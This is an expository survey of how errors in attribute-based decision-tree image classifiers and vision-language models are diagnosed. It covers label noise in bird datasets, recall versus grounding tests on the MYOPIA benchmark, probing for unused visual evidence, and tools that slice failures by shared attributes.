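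Suppose the rule is that anything furry with whiskers is a cat. Out of 100 photographs of cats, ten are so blurred that the model answers "no" to both questions. It answers both correctly for the other 90. The order of the questions then decides which one gets the blame:

| Question | Accuracy if "furry?" comes first | Accuracy if "whiskers?" comes first |
|---|---|---|
| Furry? | 90 of 100 | 90 of 90 |
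| Whiskers? | 90 of 90 | 90 of 100 |

The photographs, the answers and the final labels are identical in both columns. Whichever question comes first is assigned all ten errors, and the other appears to make none. Using rates instead of counts doesn't help here. It would help if the two questions failed independently, because each would then have the same accuracy in either position. Errors on real photographs are unlikely to be independent, because blur, distance and awkward poses affect many attributes at once.

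If a photograph has only one wrong answer, the first wrong step is the same question in both trees, but at different positions. The order of the questions can therefore change which question is wrong first only when a photograph has two or more wrong answers.

Equivalent trees are common, at least for data in tables. McTavish and colleagues collected all the nearly optimal small trees for several datasets. They found about 12,800 trees on average for a dataset about re-arrests after prison. Removing trivial duplicates left about 3,900, and only about 2,100 of those gave different labels. They address this by rewriting each tree as a minimal logical formula, which is the same for all equivalent trees. For the blurred cats, the formula would have two conditions, "furry" and "whiskers", and the analyst could report that both had failed.

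A simpler check is to ask every question on the true class's path, whatever the model answered earlier. Mesabah and colleagues do this in a separate test on three to five images per class. In the kingfisher model, this requires no extra computation because the answering network computes all its attributes at once. Both cat questions then score 90 out of 100 in either order. For a single photograph, the check lists all the wrong answers, which is more useful than the first one alone for improving attribute recognition. An analyst who wants to explain how the tree arrived at its label still needs to find the first wrong step.

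### Whether the reference answer fits the photograph

The search assumes that its reference answers are correct. For AWA2 and the usual version of CUB, these answers come from lists of the attributes that each class, such as tigers or orioles, generally has. A photograph shows one animal from one side, so it may not show every attribute listed for its class.

Alaniz and Akata's model took a white tiger for a lion after answering "no stripes". In their caption, they attribute the mistake to the white tiger's lack of stripes. If the caption is accurate, the answer was right about the picture and wrong only according to the list of attributes for tigers. Many white tigers have dark stripes and a few have hardly any, so the only way to check the caption is to look at the photograph.

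A real mistake involving a Baltimore Oriole is a clearer case. Alaniz and colleagues' 2021 model labelled a female a Prothonotary Warbler because she had no black crown. The species list gives orioles a black crown, but only the males have one. Better recognition of attributes would not have prevented this mistake, since a more accurate network would have assigned an even higher probability to the crown not being black. Fixing it requires changing the list or the tree, for instance by adding another leaf for females.

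Everyday objects raise the same problem. Alaniz and Akata also used aPY, which has 15,339 photographs of objects and animals with 64 attributes. Two chairs in it follow the same path until the model has to decide whether each is made of wood. The model mislabels the chair it judges not to be wooden. Many chairs are plastic or metal, and if the attribute list describes chairs as wooden, every accurate "not wooden" answer about them counts as an error.

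With labels for both the class and the photograph, an analyst can tell these situations apart. For an attribute that the species list gives as present, there are three cases of interest:

| Visible in the photograph? | Model's answer | By the species list | By the photograph | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Wrong | Wrong | The model misread the picture |
| No | No | Wrong | Right | The list doesn't fit this individual or this view |
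| No | Yes | Right | Wrong | The model inferred the attribute from something else |

The oriole and the kingfisher with hidden wings both belong in the middle row. The bottom row is easy to miss because the search never stops there. A model that recognises the species from the bird's head and then answers every question from the list for that species scores perfectly against that list, even on questions about wings it can't see.

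### How often answers match the list

Alaniz and Akata's agreement figures have to be read with this in mind. For each photograph, they took the share of answers on its path that matched the attribute list of its true class, and then averaged over photographs:

| Collection | Correctly labelled photographs | Wrongly labelled photographs | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWA2 | 97.2% | 84.0% | 13 |
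| aPY | 89.6% | 74.4% | 15 |
| CUB | 75.3% | 71.5% | 4 |

On AWA2 and aPY, wrong labels clearly go together with answers that contradict the list. The AWA2 figure for wrong labels is close to 83%, or five out of six, which is what one wrong answer in a path of six would produce.

Alaniz and Akata conclude that a user could identify wrong predictions while the system is in use by noticing flawed explanations. The figures don't quite support this, because they compare the answers with the list for the *true* class, which a user who is unsure of the label doesn't have. The user can only compare the answers with the picture, so the path of a stripeless tiger would look flawless.

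On CUB, the difference shrinks to only 3.8 points, and the figure for wrongly labelled birds alone had a standard deviation of more than two points across training runs.

The paths may be long, because the model used up to 32 questions per bird and stopped early only when one species passed 95% probability. It got fewer than half of the birds right, so it probably didn't reach that level often. One wrong answer lowers agreement by 17 points on a path of six questions but by only 3 on a path of 32, even though it can make the label wrong in either case. Closely related species also share most of their attributes, so a bird can be mislabeled even when nearly all the answers match its true species.

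Disagreement is also common on correctly labelled birds, where about a quarter of the answers are contradictions. If these were spread independently over a path of eight questions, only about one such bird in ten would have a path without any. The label test would find a "first wrong step" for the other nine, even though their labels were correct. Independence is a crude assumption, but on these figures the label test is close to useless for explaining mistakes on CUB.

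### Noise in the bird labels

Some of that disagreement comes from the labels rather than the model. Saralajew and colleagues compared CUB's species-level labels with the original labels for each photograph, using the 112 attributes that most researchers keep. The two sets of labels agreed on only about 82% of the photograph-attribute pairs. Restricting the comparison to the most certain labels discarded almost half of the pairs and raised agreement only to about 84%, so uncertain annotators aren't the main cause of the mismatch.

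A model that labeled every photograph exactly as the annotators did would therefore match the species list about 82% of the time. On a path of eight questions, again assuming independence, it would match the list on all eight only about a fifth of the time. As Saralajew and colleagues point out, a model can score well above 82% only by predicting attributes that are typical of the species but not visible in the picture.

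They give three sources of disagreement. Pose, occlusion and low resolution hide attributes, especially of the wings and tail. The majority vote erases differences within a species, such as those between males and females. Annotators also make mistakes, sometimes marking body and tail attributes as present in photographs that show only the head.

In nearly two thirds of the disagreements, the annotator records an attribute as present and the species list gives it as absent. The oriole and the kingfisher illustrate the less common case, in which a listed attribute is missing from the photograph. An analyst who checks only for hidden or missing attributes would therefore overlook most of the disagreements. For example, a marking might appear in only a minority of a species' photographs, so the list gives it as absent. A model that correctly reports the marking leaves the path, as does one that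 overlooks a black crown.

Using the photograph labels as the reference instead would fix the oriole case but introduce other errors. Koh and colleagues mention that some workers might call a belly red where others call it rufous, a reddish brown. Both answers are reasonable, but CUB lists red and rufous as separate attributes, so they could lead down different branches. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) adopts the majority vote because it improves overall performance, but warns that it can harm fairness in some cases.

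Saralajew and colleagues tested how well a bird's species can be predicted from the annotators' labels for its photograph. They trained several kinds of classifier on these labels alone, without the pictures, and the best named 37.5% of the test birds correctly. So an analyst who replaced every answer on a path with the annotator's answer could still not expect to reach the right bird most of the time.

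The species list and the photograph labels are more useful for diagnosis when used together. The analyst needs only the tree and the true class to find the node where the path turned away from the true species. The photograph's label, or the photograph itself, then helps the analyst decide whether the classifier misread the attribute at that node. The annotators' "not observable" score adds a reference answer besides yes and no. For the flying kingfisher, "black wings?" would then count as a question that can't be answered from the photograph.

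## What a wrong step says about the cause

Hidden wings are only one reason a model might wrongly answer "no" to "black wings?". The model might misread wings that are in plain view, or the wings might be a dark brown that some people call black and others don't. A vision-language model might also reply with a sentence that the program can't interpret. The path can look much the same in all these cases, but the repairs are different, so an analyst needs a test for each cause:

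| Cause of the wrong step | Test | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| The program couldn't read the answer | Read the model's full reply | The reply contains a clear answer that the program missed |
| The photograph or its label is ambiguous | Show people the photograph, with "can't tell" as an option | They can't tell, or they agree with the model against the label |
| The question is badly posed | Ask several people the question about a clear photograph | They disagree |
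| The model doesn't connect the attribute with the class | Give the model the class name without the photograph | It answers wrongly |
| The model can't recognise the attribute | Give the model the photograph without the class name | It answers wrongly, although it was right when given the name |

It makes sense to run the tests in this order because reading the reply takes almost no effort, and a misread reply or a bad label would make a capable model look unable to recognise the attribute. A wrong step can also have several causes.

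### With the name and with the photograph

Mesabah and colleagues ran the last two tests on three vision-language models as part of their MYOPIA benchmark. The models (GPT-4o, Qwen-VL Max and LLaMA-3.2 11B Vision) are well behind the best models of late 2026, so the accuracy figures are dated, but the tests would work the same way on a newer model.

The benchmark has four trees: one for German traffic signs, one for handwritten digits, one for CIFAR-10 and one for MSCOCO, a collection of everyday scenes. A language model proposed questions for each node and scored them on clarity, visual relevance and how evenly they divided the remaining classes, among other things. A person then checked and corrected the trees. Each vision-language model classified 850 to 1,000 images per collection in two ways. It followed the tree, and it also named the class directly, choosing from the full list in a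 single call. Accuracy in per cent was as follows, with the direct method first and the tree second:

| Collection | Classes | Longest path | GPT-4o | Qwen-VL Max | LLaMA-3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | 43 | 15 questions | 71.1 / 57.7 | 47.1 / 24.6 | 37.1 / 33.2 |
| Digits | 10 | 4 questions | 91.5 / 34.6 | 94.4 / 29.3 | 59.3 / 7.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 4 questions | 87.9 / 76.0 | 77.6 / 56.6 | 36.7 / 16.4 |
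| MSCOCO | 90 | 11 questions | 72.8 / 46.7 | 74.8 / 39.7 | 23.8 / 3.7 |

The tree scored lower in all 12 pairings, by between 3.9 and 65.1 points. The main reason is unlikely to be that the model wasn't given the list of possible classes. When Mesabah and colleagues added the list to GPT-4o's node questions, accuracy changed by between −5 and +4 points, on samples of 20 to 50 images.

The result for traffic signs is less certain than the others. Mesabah and colleagues tried up to ten wordings of the direct prompt, and on traffic signs the table uses the best one for all three models. LLaMA averaged 16.6% across the ten wordings, half of what it scored with the tree. When both methods also received written descriptions of the classes and a caption of the image, the tree instead beat direct classification on traffic signs for GPT-4o (65.0% against 63.6%) and Qwen (52.3% against 49.0%). On digits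 and everyday objects, most of the tree's losses are too large for such prompting choices to explain.

To investigate the losses, Mesabah and colleagues took the questions on the path to each class and asked them under two matched conditions. In one, the model received the class name and no image, which tests recall. In the other, it received an image and no class name, which tests grounding, meaning recognition of the attribute in the image itself. The table gives the share of correct answers in per cent, with recall first and grounding second:

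| Collection | GPT-4o | Qwen-VL Max | LLaMA-3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | 79.6 / 72.8 | 77.5 / 75.2 | 50.5 / 49.3 |
| Digits | 80.0 / 63.2 | 51.6 / 24.0 | 35.8 / 40.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 97.5 / 89.7 | 100.0 / 82.3 | 100.0 / 57.7 |
| MSCOCO | 95.8 / 89.3 | 94.7 / 87.1 | 87.7 / 76.1 |
| Mean gap, in points | 9.5 | 13.8 | 12.6 |

LLaMA's results on CIFAR-10 are the clearest case of a grounding failure. The model answered every question correctly when given the name, but only 57.7% when given the picture. CIFAR-10 pictures are only 32 pixels wide, so some of the attributes may be hard for anyone to make out. On traffic signs, the same model scored about 50% in both conditions, so it was already failing when given only the name.

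A wrong answer from the name doesn't always mean the model lacks knowledge. GPT-4o's six worst traffic signs, at 33.3% each, were "End Truck Passing Ban" and the five arrow signs, and their names don't determine what the signs look like.

The gap between the two conditions is also an imperfect measure of grounding. Mesabah and colleagues treat it as a diagnostic sign rather than a causal estimate, because the conditions give the model different inputs. Their reference answers describe the class, not the individual image, so the gap widens when the model correctly answers "no" about an attribute hidden in the image.

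Qwen named 94.4% of the digits correctly but answered only 24.0% of the questions about their shape correctly. Nearly all of those questions have two options, so a model that couldn't make out the strokes should score near 50% by guessing. The much lower score suggests a fault in the questions or in how the replies were read. The tree's first question, about the number of loops, has no fixed answer for a 4 or a 2, because people write a 4 with an open or a closed top and a 2 with or without a loop.

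### When the missing piece is knowledge

Tan, Qing and Gong (2025), in *The LLM Bottleneck*, found a different weakness in openly available models. They tested whether vision-language models could place a photograph correctly at every level of a biological classification, such as order, family, genus and species. They then replaced the photograph with the species name and asked the same multiple-choice questions. On CUB's birds, the language part of Qwen2.5-VL-7B then got every level right only 63.9% of the time.

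GPT-4o got every level right 98.8% of the time when given the name and 82.0% of the time when given the photograph. Missing knowledge therefore can't explain most of its errors on photographs, which agrees with its results in MYOPIA.

The kind of question probably accounts for much of the difference between the two studies. Nothing in a photograph of a blue jay shows that it belongs to the order Passeriformes, whereas the questions at MYOPIA's nodes are meant to be about visible properties. A tree built from colours and shapes instead of family names should therefore produce fewer failures of recall and more failures of recognition.

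Tan and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on the internal numbers that Qwen2.5-VL-7B computes for an image, and these classifiers outperformed the model's own answers. The researchers conclude that the visual information survives inside the model but the language part fails to use it. But a classifier can learn the classification from its labelled training examples, so its success shows only that the image information was sufficient, not that the model already had the biological facts.

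### Recognised inside the model but not used

"The model can't recognise the attribute" also covers two faults. The model's internal representation of the image may lack the information, or may contain it but the model doesn't use it to answer. Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Unused*, tried to tell these faults apart with a probe, a small classifier that takes a network's internal numbers as input. They asked two models about the colour, material or shape of objects in about 6,000 photographs. For each wrong answer, they checked whether the probe could find both the object and its correct attribute in the model's representation of the image.

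The probe found both in 84.4% of the errors by LLaVA-1.6-7B and 70.0% of those by Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Since a probe can report evidence that isn't there, Veikherman and colleagues also derive a lower bound. They add noise to the object and see how often the probe then finds nothing. Their assumption is that the probe would find nothing at least that often if the evidence were truly missing. It follows that

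share of errors with unused evidence ≥ 1 − *m* / *m*<sub>noise</sub>

where *m* is the share of errors in which the probe finds nothing, and *m*<sub>noise</sub> is the same share after the noise is added. The bounds are 77.5% for LLaVA and 61.0% for Qwen.

An experiment on the models supports the distinction. Veikherman and colleagues increased the weight the model gives to the part of the image containing the object, which corrected 25.2% of the errors where the probe had found the evidence and 12% of the others. About three quarters of the errors in the first group remained, even though this was a fairly direct attempt to make the model use whatever evidence was there.

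A model that fails a grounding test may therefore need a better way to access the information its image encoder already supplies, rather than a better encoder.

### Answers the program could not read

Mesabah and colleagues let the models answer in free text. Their program searched each reply for one of the allowed answers, and if it found none, it marked the whole path as unresolved, which counted as wrong. This happened on 10.8% to 22.0% of paths, depending on the collection.

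They then ran the replies through a more forgiving program, which accepted number words, reordered or hyphenated labels, synonyms for shapes, and yes/no answers phrased as full sentences. Refusals and hedged replies stayed unresolved. The effect on tree accuracy, averaged over the three models, was modest:

| Collection | Unresolved before | Unresolved after | Tree accuracy before | Tree accuracy after |
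|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | 14.7% | 11.0% | 38.5% | 40.0% |
| Digits | 18.6% | 11.1% | 23.9% | 28.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10.8% | 3.7% | 49.7% | 53.5% |
| MSCOCO | 22.0% | 16.2% | 30.0% | 34.6% |

Re-reading the replies recovered between 1.5 and 4.7 points, far less than the tree had lost. LLaMA produced 97% of the unresolved paths on MSCOCO, largely because it tended to restate a "no" as a whole sentence. An analyst who blamed those paths on its vision would have misidentified the cause.

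The unresolved rate may understate the problem, because the original program took the first allowed answer it found. If the model replied "It isn't a circle, it's a triangle", the program would record "circle" and send the image down the wrong branch. That would count as an ordinary wrong step, and only someone who read the reply would notice the mistake. Asking the model to reply with the number of an option avoids both problems. Mesabah and colleagues did this in their second answer format, which removed all of GPT-4o's unresolved replies but did not consistently improve accuracy.

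### Even splits and hard questions

The position of a wrong step is weak evidence of its cause. On traffic signs, node accuracy pooled over the three models was 86.7%, 75.3%, 76.3%, 87.0% and 76.8% from the root down, so later questions weren't consistently harder. The models also differed widely, which can't be seen in the pooled figures. In the image-only test, GPT-4o was right on 97.7% of root questions but only 57.4% of third-level questions, while LLaMA was right on only 55.3% of root questions.

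How evenly a question divides the classes was a somewhat better guide to a node's accuracy. Mesabah and colleagues called a node evenly split if its largest branch held at most 60% of the remaining classes. Evenly split nodes averaged 81.6% accuracy, and lopsided nodes averaged 88.2%.

This conflicts with the standard way of building a decision tree, which is to choose the question with the highest information gain, meaning the one whose answer removes the most uncertainty about the class. If all classes are equally likely and each lies on only one branch, the information gain of a question equals its split entropy:

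*H* = −Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *p<sub>j</sub>* log<sub>2</sub> *p<sub>j</sub>*

where *p<sub>j</sub>* is the share of the remaining classes on branch *j*. For a yes/no question, *H* is highest, at 1 bit, when half the classes are on each side. A question that separates one class in ten has an *H* of only 0.47 bits. The standard method therefore favours the even splits that these models found harder.

But lopsided questions make paths longer, and every extra question is another chance to go wrong. A rough calculation for 64 classes shows the trade-off, assuming that every node has the same split and that errors are independent:

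| Split at every node | Bits per answer | Average questions | Accuracy per question | Images reaching the right leaf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 / 50 | 1.00 | 6.0 | 81.6% | about 30% |
| 80 / 20 | 0.72 | 8.3 | 88.2% | about 35% |
| 90 / 10 | 0.47 | 12.8 | 88.2% | about 20% |

On these numbers, moderately lopsided questions are slightly better than even ones, and very lopsided questions are worse.

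However, the 6.6-point difference is weak evidence for redesigning trees. At a node with nine classes on one side and one on the other, a model that always chose the larger side would be right about 90% of the time without looking at the picture. Some of the advantage of lopsided nodes may come from this imbalance. Mesabah and colleagues call split entropy a weak correlate of accuracy and limit the finding to their four trees, and more than two thirds of the data in this analysis come from MSCOCO. They suggest testing trees whose questions the model can answer from the picture, even if those questions divide the classes less evenly.

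Wan and colleagues also had poor results with information gain. On CIFAR-100, a tree built by information gain from a network's features reached 64.5% accuracy, compared with 77.1% for their own weight-based tree. They blame overfitting: the splits suited the training images too closely. Overfitting is a different problem from questions being hard to answer, so the two studies don't confirm each other.

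Mesabah and colleagues list further limits of the whole benchmark. They tested only three models, and other trees might narrow the gap. A language model's review of the trees found no structural errors but flagged the design of some nodes, especially an arrow node with eight possible answers. Each tree result also comes from a single run.

### Ambiguous questions, photographs and labels

People often disagree about simple visual questions too, and the most direct way to find a badly posed question is to ask several people to answer it. In *A Study of Commonsense Reasoning over Visual Object Properties* (2025), two people answered questions about the properties of objects in pictures and agreed on 70% of the answers. Some disagreements came from the wording, such as whether a knife with a metal blade and a wooden handle meets a condition about its material. Others arose because it was unclear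 what the picture showed. Rewording the question would help with the knife, but the unclear pictures would need an "unresolved" answer.

Bhattacharya, Li and Gurari (2019), in *Why Does a Visual Question Have Different Answers?*, studied such disagreements on a larger scale, using about 45,000 questions about photographs that ten people had not all answered the same way. Five other people then chose the reasons for the disagreements from a list of nine. Six reasons concerned the question or the photograph: a poor image, an answer that isn't in the picture, or a question that was invalid, too difficult, ambiguous or a matter of opinion. The other three were synonyms, different levels of detail and careless answers.

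Ambiguity played a part in 81.3% of the disagreements and careless answers in only about 1.1%, counting a reason when at least two of the five people chose it. Disagreement among annotators is therefore usually a sign that something is wrong with the question or the photograph. But these were open questions such as "What is this?", and a yes/no question about one attribute leaves less room for ambiguity. Poor image quality was a reason in 23.8% of cases for photographs taken by blind people and 2.6% for those in a standard research collection.

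Collecting several opinions on every photograph is expensive, so an analyst needs a way to choose which ones to check. Wan and colleagues choose them using the branch probabilities of their neural-backed tree. They compute the entropy of the prediction at each node on the path, subtract the smallest value from the largest, and call the difference path entropy. It is high when one decision is almost evenly split and at least one other is nearly certain.

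For example, suppose the chosen branches along a path have probabilities of 0.98, 0.97, 0.52 and 0.99. The entropies are 0.14, 0.19, 1.00 and 0.08 bits, and the path entropy is 0.92. If blur in a photograph lowers the probabilities to 0.60, 0.65, 0.60 and 0.55, every decision is uncertain, but the path entropy is only 0.06. The measure therefore distinguishes a photograph that is unclear throughout from one where the model is uncertain at a single decision.

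Wan and colleagues give the example of a photograph of two animals from different classes. The node that separates the two classes gave neither a high probability, while every other node on the path gave its choice at least 96%. An ordinary network still gave one class a high probability. The label can name only one of the animals, so the model could be marked wrong for choosing the other.

They also searched ImageNet for the photographs with the highest path entropy. In half of the ones they display, the label could plausibly refer to either of two objects. The photographs for which an ordinary network was most uncertain between two classes showed no such pattern. This small display of pictures doesn't establish how often high path entropy means an ambiguous label. The model had also been trained on only 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so some of its uncertainty may have come from objects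 outside those classes.

A single uncertain node can also mean that its question is hard or badly worded. An analyst can test this by checking other photographs that reached the node. If the node is uncertain for most of them, the question is the more likely cause. If it is uncertain for only a few, those photographs and their labels are worth inspecting.

### Sorting errors by cause

Two other studies from 2026 run a fixed series of tests on each error and assign it a cause. Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, arrange their tests as a small decision tree. Their questions require a fact about something pictured, such as where an insect is native. The tree has four decisions:

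1. **Does the model recognise the subject?** It must say yes to the correct name and no to three wrong names of the same kind.
2. **If not, is the image to blame?** The researchers made clear images steadily worse until the model stopped recognising the subject, and used these as known cases of image failure.
3. **If it does recognise the subject, does it answer the original question correctly?**
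4. **If not, does it succeed when the question names the subject?** If so, the model had the fact but failed to retrieve it from the picture. If not, they classify the fact as unknown.

They ran the tests on four openly available models of 7 to 12 billion parameters. The ranges below cover the four models and leave out the images that the researchers had degraded:

| Outcome | Plants and animals | Famous people, places, logos and paintings |
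|---|---|---|
| Subject not recognised | 6.4–26.4% | 9.2–22.7% |
| Fact available only when the question names the subject | 13.0–21.3% | 14.4–21.0% |
| Fact unknown | 50.7–63.8% | 36.8–37.7% |
| Correct answer | at most 20.8% | at most 34.9% |

Most failures came after recognition, whereas MYOPIA found that recall is usually better than grounding. The very different questions may explain this apparent contradiction. "Where is this insect native?" resembles the meat-eating question at the root of the AWA2 tree more than it resembles "black wings?". Vo and colleagues had also discarded every question that any of their models could answer with a blank image.

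The order of the tests affects the totals. A model that fails to recognise an insect never reaches the question about the fact, so the "unknown fact" row leaves out every case where the model neither recognised the insect nor knew the fact. Vo and colleagues call their categories operational, meaning that each is defined by a test outcome and is not an established cause.

Probes trained to predict these outcomes before the model wrote its answer scored 97.0 out of 100 at telling degraded images from unfamiliar subjects, compared with 31.4 for random guessing. They did worst at telling an unknown fact from one the model had failed to retrieve, scoring 53.5, barely above the 49.8 for guessing. That distinction matters most for choosing between supplying a fact and rewording the question.

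Even so, using the predictions to choose a repair raised accuracy by 30.8 to 39.3 points. GPT-5, a much stronger model, made the repairs by supplying a cleaner image, a description of the subject, a reworded question or the relevant facts. In most settings, the facts contributed the most to the gain. The gain therefore reflects the quality of GPT-5's help as well as the accuracy of the diagnosis.

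*When Visual Signals Mislead* (Zhang, Zhan and Wang, 2026) studies a mistake closer to those in an attribute tree, in which a model assigns an object an attribute it doesn't have. A common explanation is that the model relies on its language training, so it labels a fire engine red whatever the picture shows. The paper's method, VISOR, tests this by asking each yes/no question twice, once with the photograph and once with a blank grey image, and recording how strongly the model favours "yes" over "no" each time. The preference with the blank image measures the model's bias without visual evidence.

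They did this with three small models on 10,791 questions about colours, materials and states, all of which had the correct answer "no". The preference with the photograph correlated with wrong answers at 0.76 to 0.84, compared with only 0.07 to 0.18 for the preference with the blank image.

The low correlation is the main finding because it shows that the bias measured with a blank image explains few of the individual errors. The high correlation is much less informative. A model answers "yes" exactly when it prefers "yes" given the photograph, so that preference necessarily predicts a wrong "yes". The preference also includes any language bias the model has.

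Zhang and colleagues find that models fail differently on colours and materials. For colours, using the blank-image result to adjust the threshold for "yes" cut false positives from 33.8% to 22.2% in Qwen2.5-VL-3B, and by more in the other two models. Part of Qwen's drop came from answering "yes" less often in general, and its overall accuracy rose by only 1.2 points. For materials, the same adjustment had no effect in two of the three models. The models often favoured the wrong answer outright, and retraining part of the image encoder separately for each of six difficult words worked better. In Qwen, this reduced the average false positive rate for those words from 38.1% to 23.9%.

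Zhang and colleagues checked the labels before treating these errors as failures of vision. The model had predicted "steel" in 45.5% of the cases where the label ruled it out. In 18 of those 20 photographs, the object looked metallic, and not counting them as errors lowered the rate to 4.5%. The same check left the rates for rubber (44.4%), paper (41.9%) and leather (26.0%) unchanged. Without the check, steel would have ranked as the model's worst attribute, although nearly all of its errors came from the labels.

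## Finding attributes that many mistakes share

An engineer with several hundred mislabelled photographs can't run a series of tests on each one, and usually wants to know first what they have in common. An attribute tree can also be used for this, by separating a finished classifier's successes from its failures instead of naming the object in a picture. Each path then describes a group of images, and its leaf gives the classifier's error rate on that group. For example, the path "in flight: yes, against the light: yes" might end in a leaf with an error rate of 80%.

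In this method, the answers along an image's path are labels from outside the classifier. The classifier may never have computed them, so the path has no first wrong step. For the same reason, the method works on any classifier, even one that uses no attributes. It finds patterns across many images but can't explain any one mistake.

### Growing a tree on right and wrong answers

The procedure has four steps:

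1. Label every image in a test collection with attributes. These can include properties that no species tree would ask about, such as blur or a cluttered background.
2. Run the classifier and mark each prediction right or wrong.
3. Grow a decision tree that predicts this mark from the attributes. At each node, the algorithm picks the attribute with the highest information gain about whether the prediction is right.
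4. Rank the leaves.

For the ranking, Singla, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction*, use two figures. The error rate is the share of a leaf's images that the classifier gets wrong. The error coverage is the share of all the classifier's mistakes that fall in that leaf. An invented test of 2,000 bird photographs with 200 mistakes shows why both are necessary:

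| Leaf | Photographs | Mistakes | Error rate | Share of all mistakes | Rate × share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In flight, against the light | 20 | 16 | 80% | 8% | 0.064 |
| In flight, not against the light | 280 | 84 | 30% | 42% | 0.126 |
| Not in flight | 1,700 | 100 | 6% | 50% | 0.029 |

The backlit birds have the highest error rate, but lowering it to the overall rate of 10% would prevent only 14 mistakes. The birds that aren't flying account for half the mistakes, the largest share, because they make up most of the photographs, but the classifier does better than average on them. The flying birds in ordinary light are the best target, since lowering their error rate to 10% would prevent 56 mistakes.

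Singla and colleagues rank leaves by the product of the two figures, which also puts those birds first. The products add up to 0.22, which is the average error rate of the leaves, weighted by each leaf's share of the mistakes. At least one leaf must have an error rate of 0.22 or more, because an average can't exceed the largest value in it.

They prefer this score to the tree's accuracy because a tree can be a poor predictor and still be informative. In their example, the classifier is wrong on 20% of all images and 45.4% of those in one leaf. No leaf reaches 50%, so the tree would predict "right" for every image and catch no mistakes, but it has still found a group with more than twice the overall error rate.

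### Faces, captions, purses and incomes

In *Towards Transparent Systems*, Bansal, Farhadi and Parikh (2014) wanted vision systems to come with a "specification sheet" listing the conditions under which they tend to fail. Their method groups mistakes that share a few attributes uncommon among the successes. One version splits each group again, producing a tree with paths such as "slow, yellow".

The method was tested on classifiers that recognised 60 celebrities with 55% accuracy and 37 kinds of animal with 40%. Each sheet was scored by the area under its precision-recall curve, which summarises how well it picks out mistakes. The tree-shaped sheets scored 0.54 on faces and 0.69 on animals, a modest improvement over the 0.45 and 0.61 for random guessing. The sheets relied on attributes labelled once for each person or species, so they could show which celebrities were hard to recognise but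 not which photographs. They therefore couldn't capture harsh lighting, one of the motivating examples, because it varies from picture to picture.

Nushi, Kamar and Horvitz (2018), in *Towards Accountable AI*, applied a method called Pandora to a system that writes captions for photographs. Crowd workers found 57.8% of its captions for 1,000 photographs satisfactory. Pandora sorts the photographs into topics, such as kitchens or baseball, and then grows a tree for each. In one comparison, these trees predicted the workers' verdicts with 75.6% accuracy, against 59.7% for a single tree for all the photographs.

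The single tree was therefore barely better than answering "satisfactory" every time. Some of the topic trees also offered little or no improvement over that baseline. Workers liked every caption in the vegetables topic, so always answering "satisfactory" would have been perfectly accurate there, and the trains tree scored 77.5% on a topic where 77.4% of captions were satisfactory. The kitchen tree was more useful, scoring 76.7% on a topic where 58.6% of captions were satisfactory.

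Pandora can also build trees from the system's own intermediate results. The object detector reported a cat in 20% of the photographs, but only 3.8% contained one, so at least four in five of its cat detections were false. "Cat" was among the ten detected features most informative about whether a caption would be satisfactory.

Barlow, a method from Singla and colleagues, takes its attributes from a second network, so people don't need to label them. This network is trained to withstand small deliberate changes to its input, because people can often recognise what the individual features of such a network respond to. For each class, Barlow keeps the 20 features most informative about the mistakes and grows a tree at most three questions deep. An engineer then looks at example images and heat maps to work out what each feature means.

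One feature appeared to respond to the buckles on purses. An ordinary network mislabelled 30.9% of ImageNet's purses overall, but 41.8% of those with a low value for this feature, and that group contained 64.1% of the mistakes. ImageNet has about 1,300 training photographs per class, so the network would have mislabelled roughly 257 of 615 purses with a low value and 144 of the other 685. The error rate was about twice as high (42% against 21%) when the buckle seemed to be missing.

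Barlow can also group images by the label the network gave them. Of the photographs it labelled Rhodesian Ridgeback, a breed of dog, 20.9% were mislabelled, and the rate rose to 31.8% among those with a low value for a dog-collar feature. A collar is a spurious cue, meaning that it is correlated with the class in the training data but doesn't define it. The buckle is part of the purse, so Singla and colleagues would call it overemphasised rather than spurious.

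Barlow and Pandora led to Error Analysis, an open-source tool from Microsoft. According to Microsoft's *Assess errors in machine learning models*, redder nodes in the tool's display have higher error rates, fuller nodes contain more of the mistakes, and thicker lines lead to nodes with more data.

The launch example in *Responsible Machine Learning with Error Analysis* (Nushi, 2021) uses census records instead of images. A model that predicts whether people earn over $50,000 was wrong for 23.65% of them. It was wrong for 96.77% of married people with capital gains above 4,401 and more than 12 years of education. That rate could come from as few as 31 people, with 30 mistakes, so a user should look at the thickness of the line as well as the colour of the node.

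### When a language model writes the list

A tree can split only on attributes in its list, so if nobody thought to include zoo fences, they won't appear on the path to any leaf. Overlapping labels can also hide a pattern. In *HiBug2*, Chen, Zhao and Xu (2025) criticise an earlier tool for labelling age as "young", "teens" or "12", which scatters similar people across several groups.

HiBug2 gets its list of attributes from a GPT model that can read images. The model compares pairs of photographs and names differences between them. It also suggests attributes that might make two similar classes harder to tell apart. The list covers the main object, the background and the image as a whole. The model then labels every image, with "not visible" as an option for some attributes. Labelling 10,000 images takes about half an hour with 50 parallel requests.

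An ordinary tree often leaves out attributes that are correlated with those it has already used. Nushi and colleagues suggest removing an attribute and growing the tree again to see what else appears. HiBug2 replaces tree-growing with a search of every combination of up to a chosen number of attributes that covers at least ten images. It reports the combinations where accuracy is more than 20 points below the overall figure.

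Chen and colleagues tested three classifiers on 850 photographs of each of five kinds of bear. Using combinations of three attributes, they found 1,086 such groups for ResNet18 (a small network), 499 for CLIP and 384 for BLIP. ResNet18 had trouble distinguishing polar bears from white teddy bears that weren't holding anything. BLIP tended to label black bears as sloth bears when the picture included something man-made, such as a zoo's iron fence.

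In *LADDER*, Ghosh, Syed and colleagues (2024) start from the classifier's mistakes rather than a list of attributes. For each class, they take the difference between the classifier's average internal representation of the images it got right and its average for those it got wrong. They then retrieve the captions or medical reports that best match this difference. A language model proposes attributes that the classifier may depend on, using only this text. They test each proposal by comparing the classifier's accuracy on images with and without the attribute.

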